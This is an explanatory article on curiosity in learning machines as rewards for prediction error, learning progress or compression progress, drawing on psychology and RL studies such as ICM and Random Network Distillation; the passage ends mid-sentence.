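# Curiosity in learning machines as a drive to resolve prediction error

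## What it means to call curiosity a drive to resolve prediction error

Curiosity is the desire to find out or explore something with no further payoff. Psychologists have tried to define it in people and animals since the nineteenth century. Since the early 1990s, computer scientists have tried to build it into machines, usually by giving a learning program a reward that depends on how well it predicts what happens around it. According to Kaplan and Oudeyer's *Intrinsically motivated machines*, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described one of the first such systems in 1991. The idea is that a curious agent encounters something its predictions did not cover and acts to resolve the mismatch. "A drive to resolve prediction error" is a fair summary of that idea, but the phrase fits several different designs, some of which behave in opposite ways.

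### The learning agent

Most of these programs belong to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical score. The program, or agent, receives an observation (a camera image, say, or the position of the pieces in a game). It takes an action. Then it receives the next observation together with a number, the reward. The agent's policy is the rule by which it chooses its actions, and learning consists in adjusting the policy so that the total reward it can expect goes up. If $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, the agent tries to maximise the expected value of

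$$r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

where $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less than near ones. Words like "knows" and "tries" are shorthand here for numbers in a program and the rules that change them.

An extrinsic reward comes from the task or the environment, such as points in a game or food for an animal. In practice, extrinsic rewards can be too rare to learn from. In *Computational Theories of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Oudeyer (2018) gives the example of a humanoid robot and a ball beyond its reach. The robot can move the ball only by pushing a joystick, which drives a toy crane, which can push the ball. If an engineer rewards the robot in proportion to the ball's speed, almost every random sequence of arm movements earns zero, since most of them never touch the joystick, and the learning algorithm has nothing to improve on. A robot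 that set its own goals, and spent its time on those where it was improving fastest, did much better. It played with its hand first, then discovered the joystick and then the crane, and within a few hours it could move the ball.

The robot's score for its own improvement is an intrinsic reward, one that the agent computes from its own learning or predictions. Designers often add the two kinds together, with a weight $\beta$ that sets how much curiosity counts:

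$$r_t = r_t^{\text{extrinsic}} + \beta\, r_t^{\text{intrinsic}}$$

A motive can be internal to an agent without being intrinsic. Oudeyer and Kaplan illustrate this in *How can we define intrinsic motivation?* with a child's homework. A child who works to avoid punishment has an external, extrinsic motive. A child who works to get a dream job later has an internal motive, but it is still extrinsic because the homework serves another end. Only a child who works because they enjoy the problems has an intrinsic motive. By the same reasoning, a reward for keeping a robot's battery full is extrinsic even though the battery is inside the robot, because the reward depends on what that particular reading means. A reward for surprising readings is intrinsic because it applies regardless of what they measure.

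Many curious agents also contain a world model, which predicts the next observation from the current one and the action chosen by the policy. Training adjusts the world model to reduce its prediction error and the policy to increase the reward. If the reward is that error, the two have opposite objectives.

### Prediction error and two kinds of uncertainty

Prediction error is the mismatch between what the world model predicted and what the agent observed. If the model produces a single guess $\hat{x}$, such as the brightness of every pixel in the next image, the error is the distance between the guess and the actual observation $x$:

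$$E = \lVert \hat{x} - x \rVert$$

If the model instead gives each possible observation a probability, the natural measure is surprisal, $-\log p(x)$, where $p(x)$ is the probability the model gave to the observation that occurred. With base-2 logarithms, surprisal is measured in bits. An event given a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, an event given one eighth has 3 bits, and an event given a probability of 1 has 0 bits. If the model's prediction is a bell curve of fixed width centred on its guess, surprisal is the squared distance between the guess and the observation, rescaled and shifted by a constant.

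Prediction error and surprisal both differ from novelty, which is how rarely the agent has met a situation before. A total solar eclipse is novel to most people who see it, but it contradicts no prediction if it begins at the minute printed in the almanac. The ten-thousandth toss of a fair coin still has a surprisal of 1 bit, even though it is no longer novel.

A large surprisal also does not show why the prediction failed. A newcomer at a bus stop cannot predict when the bus will arrive, partly because she has not learned the timetable and partly because the traffic varies from day to day. After a few weeks she will know the timetable, but the traffic will still make her uncertain. Statisticians call the part that learning can remove "epistemic uncertainty" and the part that remains "aleatoric uncertainty".

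Whether prediction error can be removed depends partly on the agent. Oudeyer notes that an activity can be unlearnable because it is inherently unpredictable or because its causes are hidden, and the agent may be unable to tell these cases apart. A computer's random-number generator follows a fixed rule, but its digits are as unpredictable as dice rolls to an agent that doesn't know the starting value and can't work it out. An agent rewarded for raw prediction error can't distinguish error that learning can remove from error that it can't. Such an agent therefore tends to keep watching a source of pure randomness, which is known as the noisy-TV problem.

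### Conflict, arousal and the information gap

The word "drive" comes from earlier psychology. In Clark Hull's 1943 theory, a drive is a bodily deficit, such as hunger, that an animal acts to reduce. Harry Harlow extended the idea in 1950 with a drive to manipulate objects, and Montgomery added a drive to explore in 1954. Robert White objected in 1959 that exploration does not behave like hunger. As Kaplan and Oudeyer describe the criticism, no deficit in the body's tissues triggers exploration, and the tendency to explore is never sated. Later theories replaced the bodily deficit with a mental one and held that people act to reduce uncertainty, or the conflict between their beliefs and what they perceive. Critics replied that people also seek out uncertainty, for example by reading detective novels.

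Daniel Berlyne, the psychologist on whom the designers of curious machines draw most, argued that curiosity starts from conflict. A stimulus that is doubtful, contradictory or out of place calls up responses or expectations that cannot all be right, and the conflict raises arousal, the general level of alertness. Exploring the stimulus, which Berlyne called specific exploration, settles the conflict and brings arousal back down. In Marvin and Shohamy's (2016) summary of this view, curiosity arises when uncertainty or a lack of information makes an animal uncomfortable. But arousal can also be too low, and a bored animal explores to raise it, with no particular question in mind. Berlyne called this diversive exploration. Together, the two kinds of exploration explain why he found that situations of intermediate novelty are the most rewarding.

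Berlyne also asked what the properties that provoke exploration have in common. He listed novelty, surprisingness, incongruity, complexity and ambiguity, and named them collative variables because each depends on collating, or comparing, pieces of information. Surprisingness depends on comparing what the animal expected with what it perceives, so it is essentially prediction error. He also specified that uncertainty is subjective, meaning that it depends on the animal's own probabilities, whatever the true odds are. In a machine, a world model's probabilities play the same role. Oudeyer and Kaplan brought this idea from psychology into engineering by defining an activity as intrinsically motivating if its interest depends mainly on such comparisons and not on what the stimuli mean.

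The other psychological source, Loewenstein's *The psychology of curiosity* (1994), is narrower. It builds on William James, who wrote in 1890 of "an inconsistency or a gap" in knowledge. Loewenstein described curiosity as a form of deprivation that arises when a person notices an information gap, meaning a gap between what they know or understand and what they *want* to know. The person seeks the missing information to end the feeling. Loewenstein wanted to explain three features of curiosity that earlier theories had neglected: it is intense but short-lived, it goes with impulsive behaviour, and the answer often disappoints. Marvin and Shohamy see the theory's innovation in its attempt to describe concretely how much a piece of information is worth to the person who lacks it.

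An information gap and a prediction error overlap, but they differ in timing and awareness. An information gap exists before the answer arrives, whereas a prediction error exists only afterwards, so a machine driven by prediction errors has to learn where they are likely before it can look for them. Feeling an information gap also requires awareness of not knowing. Someone who is sure that Sydney is the capital of Australia feels no gap, and would get a large prediction error on hearing that it is Canberra. Someone who knows that she doesn't know the capital feels the gap, and the answer surprises her much less. Confident mistakes therefore produce the largest prediction errors and the least curiosity, at least until the error has happened.

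### Three senses of "pattern completion"

Descriptions of curiosity often refer to "completing a pattern," a phrase with at least three easily confused senses.

The simplest case is filling in a missing part from memory or statistics. Given "1, 4, 9, 16, 25", a system that has met the sequence often enough will supply 36. It can do so without being curious, noticing that anything is missing, or understanding the sequence. World models fill in missing parts at every step, and so do language models, which learn by predicting the next piece of a text.

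Completion can also mean closing a felt gap in knowledge, which is Loewenstein's sense. A reader who finds the last page torn out of a mystery can imagine several endings, but she wants to know which one the author wrote, and she will go to a library to find out. Completion in this sense requires the system to seek information it does not already contain.

The remaining sense is finding a regularity that shortens the description of the data. Someone who sees that 1, 4, 9, 16, 25 are the squares of 1 to 5 can keep the rule instead of the list. No number was missing and no new data came in, but the same observations now take less space to store, and the saving grows with the length of the list.

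Different families of curiosity models use different senses. Models that reward prediction error use filling-in, where the world model completes the pattern and the reward measures how wrong the completion was. Models that reward compression progress, an idea of Schmidhuber's, use the shortening of descriptions, and reward the agent for finding a rule that lets it store its past more briefly. Models that reward learning progress, the improvement in an agent's predictions that results from new experience, also use filling-in, but they reward improvement, as compression progress does. The two senses are also mathematically related, because an efficient code uses about $-\log_2 p$ bits for an event to which the model gives probability $p$, so a model that predicts the same data better can also store it in less space.

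Models that reward information gain, the amount by which an observation changes the agent's beliefs about how its surroundings work, come closest to Loewenstein's sense of curiosity. They include a gap in knowledge and the closing of that gap, but not the feeling the gap produces. The same is true of curiosity in active inference, a theory that treats the brain as a system that keeps expected surprise low. In that theory, perception infers the hidden causes of sensory input, and the brain chooses actions partly to reduce uncertainty.

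### What "resolve" can mean

Even if an agent's motive concerns only prediction error, a designer might build at least four rewards from it.

The designer can make the reward proportional to the prediction error, so that the agent seeks error. This can reasonably be called a drive to resolve error, because the error is resolved as a by-product. The policy takes the agent to wherever the world model predicts badly, the world model trains on what the agent finds there, the error falls, and the agent moves on to the next weak spot. This argument holds only while the errors are epistemic, meaning that they come from what the model has yet to learn. If they are aleatoric, meaning that they come from randomness in the environment, the agent never moves on because the error never falls.

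The opposite choice is to increase the reward as the error shrinks, so that the agent avoids error. Oudeyer and Kaplan write this reward as a constant divided by the error and call it a motivation for familiarity. They count it as an intrinsic motivation because it depends only on comparing predictions with observations. They also note that it will not typically push an agent to explore. Such an agent resolves its prediction errors in the sense that it has very few of them, but it does this by staying where little unexpected happens.

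Kaplan and Oudeyer describe Schmidhuber's 1991 proposal as reducing prediction error instead of maximising or minimising it, so that the reward depends on the *fall* in error. "Minimise" and "reduce" mean nearly the same thing in ordinary English, but here they lead to different behaviour. An agent rewarded for low error can simply go where its error is already low. To be rewarded for falling error, it has to find a place where its error is still high and can come down.

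A fall in prediction error measures learning only if the agent compares its predictions about the *same* kind of situation before and after an experience. Oudeyer and Kaplan describe a robot that watches a leaf blowing in the wind, which it cannot predict, and then turns to a white wall, which it predicts perfectly, so its error drops sharply. If the reward is the difference between earlier and recent error, the robot receives a large reward for turning its head, even though it has learned nothing about leaves or walls.

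Berlyne's intermediate novelty can also be written as a reward that peaks at a middle value of the prediction error. This reward matches the psychology better than one that peaks at either extreme, but someone has to choose the middle value. Oudeyer and Kaplan doubt that a single value could suit every situation a robot meets.

### Three screens

A small example shows how these motives differ. An agent faces three screens, each showing a 0 or a 1 at every tick of a clock. It can watch one screen at a time, its choice doesn't affect what the screens show, and none of them gives an extrinsic reward.

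- Screen A always shows 1, and the agent knows this.
- Screen B also always shows 1, but the agent does not know it. The agent starts with a uniform prior over the frequency of 1s, which means that it treats every frequency from 0 to 100 per cent as equally plausible.
- Screen C shows the tosses of a fair coin, and the agent knows that the coin is fair.

Which one should a curious agent watch?

At the first tick, the agent assigns a probability of one half to a 1 on both screens B and C, so the first digit will surprise it equally on either. On C, all the uncertainty is aleatoric. The agent already knows everything there is to know about the coin, so watching cannot reduce it. B is in fact constant, so continued watching will reduce the uncertainty towards zero, but the agent cannot count on that at the start because, for all it knows, B could be another coin.

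In the everyday sense of the word, a curious agent would watch B, the only screen that offers anything to learn. An agent that seeks error will end up at C, because its errors on B shrink as it learns and its errors on C never do. An agent that avoids error will watch A. The intermediate-novelty agent's choice depends on the level of error its designer sets it to prefer, and if that level matches the coin's, it too will watch C forever. Only the agent rewarded for reducing its error, measured separately for each screen, will choose B for the reason a person would.

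It will not stay there, however, because B becomes like A as the agent learns. Kaplan and Oudeyer use the term "progress niche" for a situation in which an agent's predictions are improving fastest. They stress that such niches depend on the agent's body, its learning method and what it has learned so far, rather than being fixed features of the environment, and that they disappear as the agent exploits them.

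## Rewarding the prediction error itself

Rewarding an agent for its prediction errors can make it seek out what it cannot yet predict. Schmidhuber (2005), in *Self-Motivated Development Through Rewards for Predictor Errors / Improvements*, dates his first design of this kind to 1990. Its world model was a recurrent neural network, which carries information from one step to the next. The network predicted the agent's next observation and reward from everything the agent had observed and done. The curiosity reward was proportional to the network's error.

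Each step of such an agent runs in the same order:

1. The policy receives the current observation $x_t$ and chooses an action $a_t$.
2. The world model predicts the next observation from $x_t$ and $a_t$.
3. The environment delivers the actual next observation, $x_{t+1}$.
4. The program computes the error and passes it to the policy as a reward, for instance as the surprisal $-\log p(x_{t+1} \mid x_t, a_t)$.
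5. The world model trains on the same error, so that it predicts this transition better next time, while the policy trains to repeat actions that led to large errors.

As long as the world model can learn from its errors, the agent stops repeating an action once the model predicts the result. For example, a robot that has never pushed a cup off a table will push cups until its world model predicts the fall.

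The fourth step doesn't check whether the world model can learn from its error. Schmidhuber writes that he had "implicitly and optimistically assumed" that the model would improve wherever its error was high. He dropped this assumption in his follow-up papers of 1991, where he pointed out that an agent can be rewarded indefinitely for failing to predict noise, or anything else too complex for its model. He rewarded the model's improvement instead. Since he also published the error-based design at a conference in 1991, "Schmidhuber's 1991 proposal" can refer to either reward.

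The error-based reward survived because it takes little extra computation, since the program already has to compute the error to train the world model. It was also used on hardware early. *Curiosity driven reinforcement learning for motion planning on humanoids* describes a robot called SAIL, possibly the first physical machine of this type, which turned its head back and forth and received a reward based on how badly its perceptual model reconstructed its sensor input.

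### What the three screens pay

The three-screen example puts numbers on the flaw. Screen A, which the agent already knows, pays 0 bits at every look.

On screen B, after $n-1$ looks that have all shown a 1, the agent's uniform prior gives the next 1 a probability of $n/(n+1)$, a result known as Laplace's rule of succession. The $n$th look therefore pays

$$-\log_2 \frac{n}{n+1} = \log_2 \frac{n+1}{n}$$

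which comes to 1 bit for the first look, 0.585 for the second and 0.415 for the third. By the tenth look the payment is down to about 0.14 bits. Screen C, the fair coin, pays 1 bit every time. The payments from B add up to $\log_2(N+1)$ bits after $N$ looks, so 1,023 looks at B earn 10 bits in total, and 1,023 looks at the coin earn 1,023.

An agent that can calculate its expected reward leaves B almost at once. B and the coin, C, offer the same expected surprisal only on the first look. Once B has shown a 1, the agent gives it a two-in-three chance of showing another, so B's expected surprisal falls to 0.918 bits while the coin's stays at 1 bit. The agent therefore prefers the coin while it still knows very little about B. An agent that learns by trial and error takes longer, but it also settles on the coin. On average, surprisal is the sum of information gain and noise, and a reward for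 surprisal weights both equally.

### Predicting only what the agent can affect

Camera images add a practical difficulty because they are full of detail that no model will predict to the pixel. In *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017) give the example of an agent watching leaves move in a breeze. The error in its predicted pixels stays high, so the agent keeps watching, although the leaves' motion does not affect it. They divide the causes of change in an image into things the agent controls, things it does not control but that can affect it (such as a vehicle driven by another agent), and things it does not control and that cannot affect it, such as the leaves. They argue that an agent's curiosity should cover only the first two.

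Their system, the Intrinsic Curiosity Module, tries to do this without anyone labelling the leaves. A neural network turns each observation $x$ into a list of 288 numbers, its features $\phi(x)$. An inverse model then guesses which action the agent took from the features before and after it:

$$\hat a_t = g\big(\phi(x_t), \phi(x_{t+1})\big)$$

A forward model works in the other direction and predicts the next features from the current ones and the action:

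$$\hat\phi(x_{t+1}) = f\big(\phi(x_t), a_t\big)$$

The curiosity reward is the forward model's error, multiplied by a scaling factor $\eta$:

$$r_t^{\text{intrinsic}} = \frac{\eta}{2}\,\big\lVert \hat\phi(x_{t+1}) - \phi(x_{t+1}) \big\rVert^2$$

The inverse model determines what the features contain. To distinguish a left turn from a right turn, the network has to encode how the walls shifted across the image. Encoding the leaves would not help, so training does not encourage it. If the network were trained only to make features predictable, it could output the same 288 numbers for every image and bring the error to zero. The inverse task prevents this because the action cannot be recovered from features that never change.

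Pathak and colleagues tested the module in VizDoom, a research version of the shooting game *Doom*, where the agent had to find a vest in a map of nine rooms and was rewarded only for reaching it. When the agent started 350 steps from the vest by an efficient route, neither a standard learning algorithm nor a version that predicted raw pixels ever found it. With the module, the agent reached a perfect score in 66 per cent of runs. The researchers also replaced 40 per cent of the image with white noise in an easier version of the task. The agent with the module still reached a perfect score, while the pixel-predicting agent, which had solved that task without the noise, did much worse. Each learning curve averages only three runs, but the gap between the two agents is wide.

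This filter selects by relevance to the agent's actions, which is different from learnability. In the three-screen example, the agent's actions never affect the digits. Features that only need to identify which screen the agent chose can omit the digits, and an agent whose features omit them would get no reward from either the coin or screen B.

### Fifty-four environments and a television

A year later, in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) tested how far an agent could get with this reward alone in 54 simulated environments: 48 Atari games, *Super Mario Bros.*, a juggling task, a four-legged "ant" robot, a two-player version of Pong and two 3D mazes. The agents received neither a score nor a "game over" signal. The latter reveals information about the task, because in some games an agent rewarded only for staying alive scores well. Death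 was treated as an ordinary transition, and the agents learned to avoid it because it sent them back to the start, which they could already predict.

The reward was the squared error of the world model's prediction in a feature space, and the team compared several such spaces. Raw pixels did badly everywhere. Agents using features from an inverse model, as in Pathak's module, collected more game points than random play in 75 per cent of the Atari games. Surprisingly, agents using features from an untrained network with random weights did so in 70 per cent. In *Super Mario Bros.*, an agent trained on 2,048 parallel copies of the game discovered 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses. In Pong, two curious agents playing each other kept up such long rallies that they broke the emulator.

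Random play is a weak baseline, and in some games, including *Atlantis* and *Ice Hockey*, a curious agent could do worse. Where curious agents succeed, a plausible reason is that seeking the unfamiliar also earns points. In *Breakout*, the player knocks bricks out of a wall with a ball, and the remaining pattern gets more complicated as more bricks disappear, so hitting bricks keeps the game unpredictable and scores points. Burda and colleagues suggest that game designers lay out levels to lead players from one new thing to the next, so an agent rewarded for finding the unfamiliar follows the path the designer intended. If they're right, the results are partly due to how games are designed.

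Randomness is the harder problem. If the outcomes of actions are random, even a perfect world model leaves an expected reward equal to the entropy of the outcome (its average surprisal), so the agent will seek out actions whose outcomes have the highest entropy. The team had not noticed this in its games, so it turned the noisy-TV thought experiment into an actual test. In a maze of nine rooms, with a reward of 1 for reaching the far end, an agent without curiosity never found the goal, while an agent with curiosity typically learned to reach it every time. The team then added a television to the maze and gave the agent an action that changed the television to a random channel.

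Learning slowed drastically, though some agents eventually reached the goal consistently when the team let them run for long enough. The slowdown affected agents with inverse-model features as well as agents with random ones. Pathak's white noise had been easy to filter out because it had nothing to do with the agent's actions. But when the agent controls a television with a remote, a change of picture is evidence that it pressed the button, which helps the inverse model infer the agent's action.

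### A prediction problem without randomness

An overlapping team tried changing what the agent has to predict. In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) start with a neural network $f$ that has random weights and never changes. It turns each observation into a list of numbers, which are meaningless but always the same for the same observation. A second network, $\hat f$, trains to copy the first on the observations the agent meets. The reward is the copying error:

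$$r_t^{\text{intrinsic}} = \big\lVert \hat f(x) - f(x) \big\rVert^2$$

The copy is accurate on observations that resemble earlier ones and inaccurate on unfamiliar ones. The team checked this by training the second network on many pictures of handwritten zeros and a varying number of pictures of another digit. Its error on new pictures of that digit fell as the number of training examples of it rose. The prediction error therefore measures novelty. Once the agent has seen both faces of a coin often enough, the error on each is close to zero, even if the next toss is unpredictable. This removes the agent's reason to watch the coin but doesn't give it any particular reason to work out screen B.

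Television static is a harder test than a coin because almost every frame is new, so the method depends on the copying network treating the frames as similar. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) keeps the two networks but draws the target network's output from a normal distribution to correct inconsistencies in the size of the reward.

The main test was *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which rewards can be hundreds of steps apart and most agents find few of the 24 rooms on the first level. The comparison included a version that differed only in what it predicted. It used the same random features, but predicted those of the *next* observation from the current observation and the action, as an ordinary world model does.

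| Agent | Mean final score in *Montezuma's Revenge* |
|---|---|
| Random Network Distillation | 8,152 |
| Average human player | 4,753 |
| Standard algorithm, no curiosity | 2,497 |
| Reward for error in predicting the next observation | 400 |

The agent with the ordinary curiosity reward did far worse than the agent with none. Burda and colleagues found it moving back and forth between two rooms. They had set the emulator to repeat the agent's previous action at random moments, a standard precaution against memorised sequences of moves. At the edge of a room, the agent therefore could not predict whether one more step would take it through the door. It stayed there because the unpredictable crossings kept earning it reward. A small amount of randomness in the controls was enough to cause this behaviour, although the large-scale study had reported no such trouble in its games.

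Once an agent trained with Random Network Distillation had collected all the points it could reliably get, it kept jumping back and forth over a moving skull and stepping on and off disappearing bridges, possibly because dangerous situations are hard to reach and so remain rare in its experience. The agent also failed at long-range planning. To finish the first level, a player must save two keys for the last two doors, which means passing up easier doors and the points for opening them. The curiosity reward was too small to make up for the lost points, and the agent rarely found the solution.

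### The robots that learned commands

In July 2026 a study in *Science Advances* brought curiosity rewards into the general press. Tinker, Doya and Tani (2026), in *Curiosity-driven development of action and language in robots through self-exploration*, trained simulated robots, each resembling a small truck with a crane arm, to obey commands made of a verb, a colour and a shape, such as "push left blue dumbbell". Six verbs, six colours and five shapes gave 180 commands. The robots practised 60 and were tested on the other 120. A second voice named whatever goal a robot had just achieved, even if the command had named a different one.

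The success rates reported in the press, 85.1 per cent with curiosity and 41 per cent without, come from the paper and are averages over ten robots on the unpractised commands after 60,000 rounds of training. Tinker and colleagues also trained the robots without curiosity for twice as long, and these reached 80.8 per cent. Curiosity therefore roughly halved the training time, and the researchers conclude that it is not strictly necessary for the result.

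The newspaper Herald Business wrote that the robots earned points when their predictions turned out to be wrong. The formula in the paper rewards something else:

$$\eta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\, q(z_t \mid o_t, h_{t-1}) \,\big\Vert\, p(z_t \mid h_{t-1}) \,\big]$$

Here $z_t$ is the latent state, the world model's internal description of the present situation. The distribution $p$ contains the model's probabilities for that state before the observation $o_t$, given its memory $h_{t-1}$, and $q$ contains them afterwards. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far $q$ has moved from $p$, and it is zero if nothing has changed. The robots therefore received their curiosity reward for *changing their beliefs*. A wrongly predicted pixel added nothing to this reward if it left those beliefs unchanged. OIST's *Curious robots mimic how children can learn to understand language*,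 the institute's own announcement, correctly ties the reward to "complexity", the theory's name for this change. The robots also received rewards for varied movement and for obeying the command.

This is close to information gain, but the beliefs are about the present situation. In deriving the formula, Tinker and colleagues used the latent state where an earlier version used the model's learned parameters, which hold its general knowledge of how the surroundings work. This matters for the coin because, if the latent state recorded which face came up, each toss would move it from even odds to certainty, and the reward would be 1 bit every time, as with raw surprisal. The robot is protected because the world model is trained to keep the same divergence small, so training discourages it from recording noise that does not help it predict anything. Li (2026), in *Online Reward-Punishment Learning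 from Fixed-Channel Perceptual Event Streams without Environment Rewards*, cites a 2024 study by the same three researchers as evidence that this works in practice. According to Li, noise trapped agents rewarded for prediction error, while agents rewarded for changes in the hidden state resisted it better.

Some of the results that attracted attention reveal little about curiosity. With a smaller vocabulary of 48 commands, the curious robots succeeded on only 29 per cent of the unpractised ones, so the richness of the language mattered at least as much as curiosity. In another experiment, the researchers swapped the meanings of two commands, and nine of ten robots first obeyed them, then got worse, then recovered, much as children say "went", then "goed", then "went" again. But the comparison group was robots without the swapped commands rather than robots without curiosity, so the experiment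 cannot show that curiosity caused the pattern. Better evidence comes from the middle of training, when, according to OIST, the robots knocked objects over although no task required it.

### Where a reward for error works

Burda and colleagues list four causes of high prediction error: the model has trained on too few similar cases, the outcome is random, the model lacks the information or capacity it needs, or training has failed to find a good predictor that exists. Only the first is a reason to explore. Rewarding raw error works well when that cause dominates, which in practice happens mostly in deterministic simulations where the agent can observe the relevant information and has a model large enough to learn from it.

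The agent also has to be able to reach the situations that produce the error. Pathak's agent crossed more than 30 per cent of the first level of *Super Mario Bros.* without any score, then met a pit that takes a precise sequence of 15 to 20 key presses to jump. It fell in every time. Because it never saw the far side, it made no prediction errors there and had no reward for getting across. On the third level, a previously trained agent reached a point it could not pass, stopped making prediction errors in the area it could reach, and slowly lost the skills it had. Pathak and colleagues compare this to boredom.

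Rewarding prediction error helps an agent succeed at a task only if seeking unpredictable events also moves it toward the task's goal, as it does in *Breakout*. In Li's experiments, which hid the task's reward from the agents during training, a reward for prediction error raised the average score on a pole-balancing task from 9 to 81. On a small taxi-driving puzzle, a similar reward lowered the score from −772 to −1,263. Li's preprint uses these figures to show the advantages of his own method, but the contrast between the two tasks does not depend on that method.

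Researchers still reward prediction error, usually with a correction. In *Learning to See through Action*, Zarifis, Filntisis and colleagues (2026) had a simulated robot arm collect the images from which it learned to see. Their baseline agent was rewarded for images that it reconstructed badly. Rewarding only the world model's raw prediction error reduced the final reconstruction error by 3.7 per cent relative to that baseline, and combining the two rewards reduced it by 6.8 per cent. But raw prediction error also favoured large, sweeping movements, because they change the image more. The reduction was 14.5 per cent when the researchers compared each prediction error with a learned estimate of the usual error in that situation, so that an error that is always high brings almost no reward.

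## Rewarding improvement in prediction

When the reward is improvement in prediction, an agent is rewarded for an error only if its world model learns from it. Schmidhuber (1991), in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, defined curiosity as the desire to improve a predictor of the environment's reactions, and used this definition to correct two faults in his earlier design. That design drew the agent to noise. It also gave the agent no way to start with the easy parts of its surroundings, because hard parts produce larger errors for longer. To do so, an agent needs some estimate of how much its predictions would improve with more practice at each part.

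Schmidhuber's system gets this estimate from an additional predictor, the confidence module, which learns how wrong the world model tends to be in each situation. At each step:

1. The policy chooses an action, sometimes at random, and the world model predicts the result.
2. The environment responds, and the world model trains on its error.
3. The confidence module trains on the same error, so that its estimate for this situation moves up or down.
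4. The agent receives the module's old estimate minus its new one as a reward.

If the world model is getting better at predicting a situation, its errors are smaller than the module's estimate, so the estimate drops and the agent receives a reward. If the errors grow, the reward is negative. For pure noise, the estimate settles near the average error and then moves up about as much as down, so the rewards cancel out over time.

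Schmidhuber tested the system in an artificial world of 100 states, some of which reacted predictably and some at random. The world model's error on the predictable reactions fell up to ten times faster than with random search. He did not report a comparison with his own error-based reward, so it is unclear how much of the speedup came from rewarding improvement rather than error.

An agent also has to predict where it will improve. *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)* (Schmidhuber, 2010) describes a room full of red and blue boxes. Every red box contains a new geometric pattern that is easy to learn, and every blue box contains noise. After opening a few of each, the agent can learn a simple policy of opening the next unopened red box. It has made no progress on that box yet, but it improved on earlier red boxes.

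### A total of one bit

In the three-screen example, the agent can measure its improvement by scoring each digit twice, once before learning from it and once after. At the $n$th look at screen B, which always shows 1, the agent gives the 1 a probability of $n/(n+1)$. After adding that 1 to its record, it would give the same digit a probability of $(n+1)/(n+2)$. The reward is the fall in surprisal:

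$$\log_2\frac{n+1}{n} - \log_2\frac{n+2}{n+1} = \log_2\frac{(n+1)^2}{n(n+2)}$$

This comes to 0.415 bits for the first look, 0.170 for the second, 0.093 for the third and only 0.012 for the tenth. In the sum of these rewards, each "after" term cancels the next "before" term, leaving a total of $1 - \log_2\frac{N+2}{N+1}$ after $N$ looks. However long the agent watches, its total reward from B never exceeds 1 bit, its initial surprisal.

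Screen A gives no reward because the agent already knows it, so its surprisal is 0 before and after learning. Screen C gives no reward either, because the agent knows that the coin is fair and every toss has a surprisal of 1 bit both before and after learning.

Boredom follows from the formula without any extra rule. Watching B is rewarding at first, but the reward soon becomes very small, and the agent then prefers anything else it can still learn. When nothing is left to learn, the agent has no preference among the three screens.

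The coin is harmless here only because the agent knows it is fair. Suppose instead that the agent starts with the same uniform prior for C as for B, and has seen 50 heads in 100 tosses. It now predicts heads with probability 1/2. The next toss is a head, and the agent's estimate moves to 52/103. The new estimate gives that same head a higher probability than the old one did, so the agent receives a reward of 0.014 bits. But its predictions of later tosses are now slightly worse, because 1/2 was correct. After 100 observations of B, the reward for the next one would be only about a hundredth as large. An agent that measures its progress on the observation it has just trained on can mistake fitting noise for learning.

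### Paying for saved bits

Schmidhuber's later theory measures improvement over everything the agent has observed. As he sets it out in *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008), the agent stores its whole history of actions and observations and keeps looking for a shorter way to encode it. Whenever it finds one, its reward is the number of bits saved:

$$r = L(p_{\text{old}}, h) - L(p_{\text{new}}, h)$$

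Here $h$ is the history up to now, $p_{\text{old}}$ and $p_{\text{new}}$ are the predictor before and after learning, and $L$ is the number of bits needed to write down the predictor and the corrections for its errors. Both predictors must be scored on the same history, including the latest observation. Otherwise the agent could improve its score by moving on to easier data.

The predictor's length has to count as well. A program that contained a copy of the entire history would make no mistakes, but it would be as long as the history and so save nothing. Counting length also means that 52/103 is no improvement on one half as an estimate for the coin, because it takes more bits to write down and saves less than a hundredth of a bit over 101 tosses.

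Of all the curiosity rewards, this one most literally treats curiosity as the discovery of patterns. *Driven by Compression Progress* uses the example of Newton's law of gravity, a short law that lets anyone who knows it encode observations of falling apples and many other objects in far fewer bits. An agent that had stored a thousand digits from screen B at one bit each, and then noticed that all of them were 1s, could replace them with a rule and a count and get nearly a thousand bits of reward at once. The agent in the previous calculation earned at most 1 bit from the same screen because it scored only the latest digit each time and started with a predictor that could learn from every look.

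Schmidhuber uses the same quantities to define beauty and interest. Of two comparable things, the one with the shorter description is more beautiful to a given observer. A face close to the observer's mental prototype is beautiful because the observer needs to store only small deviations from it. A thing is interesting while its description is getting shorter, so interestingness is the first derivative of beauty and drops to zero once the observer has learned the regularity. A dark room and a screen of white noise are both boring because neither description can get any shorter. By the same reasoning, a listener would avoid both a song he has just heard ten times and one so strange that he can't find any order in it. Schmidhuber extends the account to art, science and jokes, but he supports these extensions only with examples that fit, which are much weaker evidence than an experiment that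 could have contradicted them.

No program can compute the ideal version of this reward in general, because it depends on the history's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of its shortest possible description. Rescoring the entire history after each learning step also takes longer as the history grows. Schmidhuber suggests doing some of this work in occasional "sleep" phases, and notes that the systems built up to 2010 scored only parts of their history. He also gives a variant that accounts for running time, in which halving the time needed to reproduce the history counts as much as saving one bit.

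A more basic weakness is that an agent may get no reward for progress until it has found the whole pattern. For example, a screen might show a million binary digits from a random-number generator whose rule the agent could find with enough work. Finding the rule would save almost a million bits, but until then every hypothesis the agent tries saves nothing, and it gets the same reward as for watching coin flips. Schmidhuber accepts that an agent will be discouraged from working on patterns that are hard for its predictor to detect. This is sensible if the agent has easier things to learn, but it also biases the reward towards regularities that can be learned gradually.

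### Deciding what counts as the same activity

The 1991 experiment had only 100 distinct states, so a program could compare its current and earlier errors in each state. A robot with continuous sensors and motors never meets exactly the same situation twice. To measure whether its predictions are improving, it must first group situations together, without being told that gripping a toy and turning its head are different activities.

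Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007), in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, had the robot work out these groups for itself. Their algorithm, Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity, runs as follows:

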